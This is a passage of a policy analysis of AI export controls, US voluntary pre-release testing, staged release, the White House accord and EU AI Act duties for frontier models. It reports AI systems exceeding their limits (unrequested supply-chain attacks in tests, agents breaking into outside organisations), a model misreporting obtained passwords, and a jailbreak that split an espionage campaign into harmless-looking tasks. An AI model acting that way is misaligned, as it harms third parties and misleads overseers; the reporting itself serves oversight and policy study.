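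Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the restrictions (Sawicki, 7 July 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Anthropic had negotiated instead of suing. The courts therefore never decided whether the letter was lawful.

### Whether remote use is an export

Commerce relied on two provisions. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which provides for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and expressly allows Commerce to impose them by informing one exporter. However, the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. Kessler testified that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He may be right about is-informed letters in general, but to use this section the government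 would also have to show that frontier models had already gone through the identification process.

The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Concern about this had some basis, since a group linked to the Chinese state had used ordinary Anthropic accounts for its espionage campaign in 2025. But the letter applied to all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". The letter also left Americans free to use the models, so a spy could evade the ban by posing as one. This weakens an argument the government could make for covering all foreigners, which is that spies hide their nationality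 and would easily evade a ban limited to Chinese and Russian users.

Both provisions also apply only if there is an export. In June 2026, BIS's website still carried its old opinions that remote computing is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* goes through the regulations in more detail. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, source code or network design.

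The best counterargument is that access does give away some of the technology if a rival can collect enough answers to train a similar model, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is imperfect because distillation can be cheap and automatic, while reconstructing source code is slow. Even so, distillation takes a large number of answers, so it might justify treating mass collection as an export, but it is a poor reason to require a licence for an individual programmer abroad.

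Rozenshtein also considers the theory that the models' answers could be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so working instructions for a controlled cyber weapon might qualify. That would support a licence requirement for a narrow class of answers. Commerce instead named the two models as a whole, which makes sense under this theory only if Anthropic's filters could not keep the dangerous answers from foreigners.

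The government's case is much stronger for the weights. Sending them abroad would resemble any other transfer of technology, and giving a foreign employee direct access to them would probably be a deemed export. The case against the letter seems stronger for ordinary use through an API. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, and BIS's November rule, which regulates the chips in a data centre but not the rental itself, both support that view.

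A court might never reach these questions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger has to show that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that its decision was unreasonable.

### The powers that remain

Without 4E091, an American developer no longer needs a licence to export its weights simply because they came from a very large training run. BIS can still restrict particular recipients and uses, such as foreign military intelligence, and impose licence requirements by letter. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing arrangement in the president's executive order of June 2026.

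BIS could also publish a new control quickly. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary classification for items that BIS has not yet placed on its permanent list. BIS could describe the abilities or technical features that concern it, so every developer would know where the limit was.

The deletion left a gap in the controls on models trained abroad. If a company in Singapore trains a frontier model on lawfully imported Nvidia chips and sends the weights to a Chinese customer, the deleted provision would have covered those weights. Without it, BIS has to find another connection to American technology or attach conditions to the chips. It has attached such conditions at least once, in a January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China that requires cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them.

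None of these powers helps much once the weights are public, because American export regulations generally do not apply to published technology and software.

### Speed, criteria and allies

The argument for acting by letter is that it is faster. Companies had four months to prepare for the Diffusion Rule, but if officials learn that a new model can help criminals attack hospitals, they cannot spend four months collecting comments. A letter also avoids publishing details of the weakness that attackers might use.

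If Anthropic's account is right, the Anthropic letter was a poor fit for that kind of emergency, because the government had taken part in weeks of safety testing before Fable 5's launch and the jailbreak showed abilities that other models on the market also had. If Sacks is right, the government had first asked for a repair and Anthropic had refused, which makes the urgency easier to understand. Even then, a worldwide ban on foreign users was an odd response to a dangerous jailbreak, since an American criminal could have used it too.

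Nobody outside the government knows what standard Anthropic failed to meet. The company warned that if every frontier developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop. Duncan (2026) reported that House members from both parties asked on 18 June why the government had acted and whether Anthropic's rivals should expect the same.

The lack of published criteria also makes it hard to tell whether the government was treating Anthropic like any other company. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the export restrictions. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar cyber abilities. These facts do not show that the letter was retaliation, but Commerce could have used published criteria to rule that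 out.

The Transformer opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Anthropic's objection was narrower. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. A law could work as quickly as a letter if it allowed a short emergency suspension, after which officials would have to publish their reasons and defend them before a judge.

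Foreign customers had even less protection than Anthropic, since they were not party to the negotiations. At a G7 lunch in June attended by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned that the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". He said that this would hurt the American AI companies as well as the economies building on their products. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, points out that some of the users who lost access were working on defence against cyberattacks. The letter applied equally to users in allied and adversary countries, which the Diffusion Rule had treated differently.

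Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allied governments negotiate guarantees of access. These guarantees would have to bind the US government as well as the developer, because Anthropic's contracts could not protect its customers from a government order. Allies have little else to bargain for in the short term. Stanford University's AI Index counts 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 35 from Chinese organisations, and no more than eight from any other country.

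Some customers may turn to Chinese open-weight models instead. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a large service that passes requests to many models. Chinese models were already spreading quickly before June and are often cheaper, so it is hard to tell from this figure how many customers left American models because of the shutdown.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. The company might then be able to cut off only foreigners, which could make a future letter less disruptive for Americans. That would also remove one of the government's reasons to hesitate. The June shutdown affected American customers as much as foreign ones, and the Americans could complain to their representatives in Congress.

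### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to restrict software exports before. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Weak encryption was easier to export, so Netscape made a browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher decrypted a message protected by a 40-bit key in about eight days. An executive order in 1996 moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and the Diffusion Rule still cited that order among its legal authorities.

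Strong encryption spread despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then closed the case without charges. Since the controls did not apply to printed books, PGP's supporters also published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in Bernstein v. United States that encryption source code was protected speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000.

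The encryption precedent applies well to open-weight models, which spread as easily as PGP did, but less well to closed models. Encryption software has to run on the user's own computer to be of much use, so exporters had to hand over the program. Anthropic's customers, however, used Fable 5 without ever having a copy of it, so the company could withdraw it worldwide in an evening.

Frontier models also cost far more to develop than encryption software did. In the 1990s, a competent programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, and foreign companies were already selling it. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so restricting a closed one can somewhat delay the spread of its capabilities, although Chinese developers are much closer behind than one would expect from the cost alone.

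The free-speech argument may also be weaker for weights. The court in Bernstein stressed that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and nobody reads a file of trillions of numbers that way. A model's answers are much easier to describe as speech. Legion made the related argument that Fable 5 and its answers counted as "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects, but it dropped its case before any judge ruled on that argument.

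### European, British and international lists

Western governments usually coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items (goods and technology with both civilian and military uses). At the end of 2025, neither the Wassenaar dual-use list nor its EU and British equivalents had an entry for model weights. The closest entry covers software specially designed to create or control hacking tools. A general-purpose model would not normally qualify, even if it is very good at hacking, because its developer did not design it specially for that purpose.

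Adding model weights to the Wassenaar control list would be hard because the members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them. The EU can act without full agreement at Wassenaar, as it did in 2025 when it added controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. It could add weights in the same way, but most of the weights worth controlling are in the United States.

European governments have something like an is-informed letter. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, a national authority can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. France could use this power to stop Mistral from exporting a closed model's weights, but it would have to tie the order to one of those uses and could not act only to protect the public from cybercrime. British law gives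 the government a similar power.

EU law defines an export to include making software or technology available electronically to someone outside the Union. That clearly covers downloading weights, but it is less clear whether it covers a user who only receives answers. Legion's case left a similar question open. European controls generally depend on the recipient's location, not nationality. An order against Mistral would not normally stop a Canadian engineer in its Paris office from using the model, whereas Anthropic needed a second letter from Commerce before its own foreign staff could use Mythos 5 again.

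## Government testing and limited release before a public launch

The Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Fable 5 after the model had gone on sale. Governments can also act before a launch, by testing the model or by arranging for a few vetted users to receive it first (staged release). In the United States and Britain, both require the developer's consent.

The American arrangement comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the first letter to Anthropic. An early draft would reportedly have made vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In May Trump declined to sign a later, voluntary draft because he feared it would slow innovation. That draft would have given the government 90 days of early access to a model. The order he signed less than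 two weeks later reduced this to 30 days. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, found no other substantive difference between the two.

### The procedure in the June order

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a testing procedure. The NSA is the country's signals intelligence agency, and CISA helps defend civilian networks.

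These agencies had to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold on it. A developer can ask the government whether a model in progress reaches the threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting CISA and White House officials, and a model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray, another law firm, calls the choice of an intelligence agency significant because a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could have had the role.

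The developer can then give the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as 30 days before release, which readers can mistake for 30 days before the public launch. For example, if a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and security companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. The order sets no minimum time between the partner release and the public launch, and it does not explain how the 30 days work for a developer that skips the partner stage.

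The order also sets no score that a model must reach before it goes on sale. If the tests go badly, officials can ask the developer to wait or to add safeguards, and they can use the time to prepare. Another part creates a clearinghouse where the government and companies check newly found software flaws and distribute fixes.

Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. The order does not define who qualifies, but its stated purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get help with AI tools. Early access also has commercial value, because a security company that receives a model a month before its competitors can sell better protection during that month. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government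 could use its say over partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws, so Commerce could still turn to export law ten days later. Anthropic could not have enforced the clause in court, because the order ends with a standard provision that it creates no rights against the government.

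### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials briefed those three, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Semafor wrote that even the large developers had not seen the details before the meeting, presumably meaning the details of the final version.

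Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. "National security risks" could cover more than the cyber capabilities in the order. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part.

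The government also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their finished form. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant, since further training can change what a model does, but it also leaves the developer less time to fix whatever the testers find.

The framework exempts open-weight models and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese open-weight models (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). A voluntary American process depends on companies wanting good relations with the American government, and Chinese developers have little reason to seek them.

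Hoefer's point explains why the framework cannot cover Chinese models, but the exemption also applies to American companies that publish their weights. A check before release matters most for these models because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published. The exemption would do little harm if open-weight models only reached abilities that closed models already had. So far that has mostly been true of hacking, where Kimi K3 did worse than the best closed models in government tests. But if an American developer were to publish a model ahead of the closed ones, the framework would give the developer no reason to go to the NSA first.

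The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings.

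The government has reasonable grounds for keeping the benchmark secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry American officials most. Those reasons do not apply to rules on confidentiality, the length of the review or the selection of partners. A small company has to decide whether to give the NSA its most valuable asset without having read the terms on which the NSA will hold it.

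Many smaller companies have models well below any plausible threshold, so the secrecy may not affect them for now. But a company that is catching up cannot plan its launch around a review if it does not know whether its model will qualify, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can ask officials they already work with. Ropes & Gray also points out that a foreign developer could raise security concerns in its own country by submitting a model to an American intelligence agency.

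On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished, with no indication of when that might change. The White House appears not to have released or revised it by early December.

### The American and British testing institutes

Governments were testing frontier models before the June order. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's NIST, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

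CAISI's tests cover biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks, so they are broader than the benchmark in the order. The order does not name CAISI and only requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. Davis Wright Tremaine still expects CAISI to have a meaningful role because much of the government's technical expertise is there.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's technology ministry, also tests models for safety and security risks before launch, by agreement with developers. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the British government's role as more institutionalised than the one in the American order, although both are voluntary.

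Both institutes can tell a developer what they found and advise their own governments, but neither can block a release. The American institute's advice could lead to action by another agency, such as BIS, which is also part of the Commerce Department. The British institute mostly tests American models, and British export law does not stop American companies from launching them.

The American government can discourage companies from opting out without prohibiting anything. Levi and colleagues note that the order contains no penalties for companies that stay out, but that these companies could be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. Ropes & Gray add that voluntary standards tend to become de facto requirements once most of an industry follows them. A developer that skipped the review and then had a serious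 incident would have to explain why it had not done what its competitors did.

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI proposed a stronger system, with mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder suspects a mixture of safety concerns and self-interest, since compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Both motives may well be present. Mandatory testing would cover the developers most likely to refuse a voluntary test, those with a dangerous model and little concern for their reputation.

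### Staged release in three cases

Staged release gives defenders a head start when a model can find unknown flaws in software. If the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and power grids get the model some weeks before anyone else, they can find and repair some of the flaws. Attackers who get the model later then have fewer left to exploit. This only helps if the repairs reach the affected computers, and hospitals and utilities often run old software that they update slowly.

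In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the first recipients as a small group of critical infrastructure companies. Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic later expanded the programme.

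The number of vulnerabilities is impressive but hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious and how many the software's makers have fixed. The approach influenced the government. The June order's clearinghouse closely resembles Glasswing, as Davis Wright Tremaine observe, and its trusted partners have much the same role as Anthropic's. The main change is that officials now help choose the partners. This may benefit smaller organisations, since a company choosing alone would probably favour large customers over a rural hospital.

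OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in stages, in June 2026. The agencies were still designing the framework at the time, so any government testing would have had to rely on OpenAI's existing agreement with CAISI. No law required OpenAI to limit access, and the decision was ultimately its own.

OpenAI restricted both early access to GPT-6 Astra and some of its functions. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under its own safety policy. Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted the model for government review and called the process "productive". The company began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities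 for a small group of testers.

This let OpenAI sell the model widely without offering everyone its most dangerous skills, but those skills are still in the weights. The refusals depend partly on classifiers, separate programs that look for forbidden requests and answers. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with the cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported on 28 September that in 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. Nobody had requested these attacks, and the targets were outside the model's assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the earlier model, did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

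All of this took place in a simulation, and ordinary customers only get Astra with its classifiers. The result is more relevant to theft, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers. The institute's findings became public more than three weeks after the rollout began, when many customers presumably already had the model. CBS News notes that under the American order, neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place.

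### Misuse through ordinary accounts

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how much an attacker can do with a closed model that anyone can buy. According to the company, the attackers told its coding agent, Claude Code, that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing a client's defences. They also split the attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, so that each looked harmless on its own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

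Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for about ten days, closing accounts and notifying affected organisations as it identified them. By then the attackers had succeeded against a small number of their targets. The model had also made mistakes, such as listing passwords as obtained when they did not work. Almost all the details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its models were powerful and that it could catch people who misused them.

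A test before launch would have been of limited help here. It can measure whether a model can scan a network, but security professionals pay for the same ability, and the attackers differed from them in who they were and why they wanted it. Staged release would have delayed the attackers if Anthropic had kept the model from the public, but companies eventually want to sell their models to everyone. Once they do, protection depends on checking customers and watching how they use the service. A state intelligence agency can probably get past a simple identity check, so Anthropic would still have had to notice the pattern across many small requests.

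The June order focuses on cyber capabilities and leaves out other kinds of misuse. In September Anthropic reported that it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. A new model that was unusually helpful with such research but ordinary at hacking would not meet the order's definition of a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements, but the order's arrangements for early access and trusted partners would not apply.

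### The White House accord

A different worry in the summer of 2026 was that models might break into computer systems without any user asking them to. On 29 September Trump published the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

The companies promised four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models, during both training and use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to keep the models out of systems they should not enter. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor will check them again. Both will report to a committee of independent board members.

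The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding" and described the approach as self-policing. The accord does not limit who may receive a model or require a company to delay a launch. Its controls work much better for closed models, because a company such as Meta cannot monitor other people's copies of weights it has published.

On 3 December administration officials met representatives of the signatories and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work before common standards exist. TNOnline's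 *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

That coordination carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of agreeing to slow development. A law requiring common safety standards would give companies a better defence than a voluntary accord does.

On 4 October, Trump also created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a duty could help officials learn of a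 theft, or a campaign like the one in 2025, while it is still under way.

Clayton seems to favour more than self-policing. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he says that developers are responsible when their products hack a website. He was responding in part to reports that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. But his task force can only make recommendations, and its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management and independent evaluation. The accord says only that it may make sense to turn the companies' promises into law "over time".

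## The European Union's duties for the most capable models

The American testing framework depends on the developer's consent and exempts open-weight models. The EU's AI Act is binding and covers both open-weight and closed models that developers place on the European market, wherever those developers are based. The developer assesses the risks of its own model and decides whether to release it, without needing official approval. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can then challenge that decision, mainly through its AI Office.

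The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

### How a model acquires the status

The act has two tiers. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Every provider of such a model needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, even for free.

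The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can qualify. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The second is designation by the Commission, which can include a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

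*Annex XIII* (Future of Life Institute copy) lists criteria for designation, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Designation could matter for a model made by distillation, which may nearly match a much larger model's abilities without crossing the compute threshold. But the Commission has to notice such a model first, because its developer has no duty to report it on compute grounds.

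*Article 52* of the act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The deadline will usually run from when the provider learns it will cross. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, points to the act's explanation that developers allocate computing power well in advance, so they know the size of a run before it ends.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the argument has to concern what the model can do, so a company might show that an inefficient training run produced a weak model. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission itself has designated a model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

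### The duties in Article 55

*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, sets four additional duties for the upper tier. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and it must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

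The last duty addresses theft, while the duty to reduce risk can affect whether a company publishes weights and which customers it accepts. None of the four duties specifically covers distillation or stops another developer from building an equally capable model.

The Commission expects providers to consider more kinds of harm than the American order of June 2026 covers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists them as cyberattacks, incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, models that escape human control, harmful manipulation, and damage to fundamental rights. A model that was good at biology but ordinary at hacking would therefore still need a full assessment.

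### What the Code of Practice adds

The act does not specify what counts as adequate security or an acceptable risk. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, provides this detail. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it complies with the act by other adequate means.

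A signatory first defines levels of risk and explains which ones it would accept. It then tests the model against them and decides whether to proceed. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory has to add safeguards and reassess, or restrict or cancel the release. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release.

The company therefore sets its own limits. This is understandable, because there is no agreed measure of how much help with a weapon is too much, but a developer in a hurry can choose a lenient limit. To reduce this risk, the code requires independent outside evaluators as well as internal tests. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company can do without outside evaluators if it cannot find a qualified one, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied.

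The most important provision for open-weight releases is that safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them, including fine-tuning, given how the company plans to distribute the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may be enough if it is offered only through an API, but it is a weak safeguard once the weights are published. The code suggests staged access as one remedy, which can mean holding back the weights at first.

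Each signatory to the code sets its own security goal for model weights by naming the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include at least outside criminals and the company's own insiders, and the goal must reflect what the model can do. The code then lists measures such as encrypting the weights, limiting who can access them and recording every device that holds them. It also covers the possibility that a model might copy its own weights out of the company. If someone steals the weights, the signatory has five days to make its first report. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives a shorter limit of two days for incidents that affect critical infrastructure.

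These security commitments do not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The American Diffusion Rule had a similar exemption, which compared models on an aggregate of benchmarks. The code uses only the word "inferior", so the AI Office could insist that a model be weaker in every ability that matters before its developer relaxes security, although the developer would probably prefer an aggregate comparison.

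Most of the companies concerned have signed the code of practice, according to the European Commission. By August 2025 these companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer. It therefore left out several of the companies most likely to publish powerful weights, although the act's duties still apply to them.

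### The open-source exemption

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, exempts some open-weight developers from the two main documentation duties, which are to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, developers must publish the weights and details of the architecture and usage, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. An open-weight model whose licence forbids commercial use would not qualify. Developers who qualify still need a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training data.

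The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The reason given in the act's preamble is that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open-source release. Publishing the weights also gives outsiders only limited information about a model's danger. They can run and test the model, but they cannot see which tests the developer ran before release or what it did about the results.

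### An open-weight model from notification to release

Suppose a company in South Korea decides on 1 December 2026 to train a model with 3×10^25 FLOP and to publish the weights worldwide the following June. It has 10,000 H100s and runs them at 40 per cent of their top speed. If training starts on 1 January, the run passes 10^25 FLOP around 30 January and ends in late March.

| Stage | What the company must do | What the Commission can do |
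|---|---|---|
| By 15 December 2026 | Notify the Commission and make any case against the status | Reject the case; designate the model if the company stays silent |
| January to May 2027 | Evaluate the model, reduce the risks and protect the weights | Request documents; test the model itself |
| Before the upload in June | Appoint a representative in the EU; complete the documentation | Block the release in an emergency |
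| After the upload | Report serious incidents; keep assessing the risks | Seek safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall; impose a fine |

The Commission would know about the model more than five months before its release. The American framework offers 30 days, and only for closed models whose developers agree. But the early notice mostly concerns computing power. Nobody can test the finished model until late March, so officials would have about two months to find any dangerous abilities and respond.

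They could test it in depth during that time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides for access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can ask for all the access the company's own staff have, and more if the evaluation requires it. It can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal the tests.

Suppose the tests show in May that the model gives substantial help with biological weapons once someone has removed its refusals. The company can remove the relevant material from the training data and retrain, or keep the model behind an API. If it insists on uploading the weights, the same regulation lets the Commission issue an emergency order to keep the model off the market. Such an order requires a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence that the company has broken the act. Inadequate risk mitigation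 could count as a breach.

A company might challenge an emergency order in court because the act's own list of measures does not mention interim orders. The power to issue them comes from the implementing regulation, a lower-ranking law that the Commission adopted in July 2026. The Commission could answer that the act allows it to restrict a model's availability and that it has to be able to do so in time.

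Once the model's weights are online, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider would have to take down its own copy and could ask hosting sites to remove theirs, but this would not remove copies that others had already downloaded. The Commission therefore needs its evidence before the weights are uploaded.

### Enforcement since August 2026

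The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that it can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine under Article 101 of the act include breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information, refusing access for an evaluation and failing to carry out a requested measure. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15 per cent of it.

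The first requests for information went out later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. More than 30 companies had to explain missing summaries of their training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models received separate requests about security.

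According to Nemko Digital, the Commission's security questions covered how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they follow those evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release. These questions are unusually relevant to proliferation because outsiders otherwise learn how a developer protects its models from theft mainly from the developer's own publications.

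By then the Commission also had incidents to examine, because during tests in the summer OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic's into three other organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission was building secure test environments so it would not have to rely on the companies' information.

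In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received the requests. She also said that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, as AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. The Commission had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

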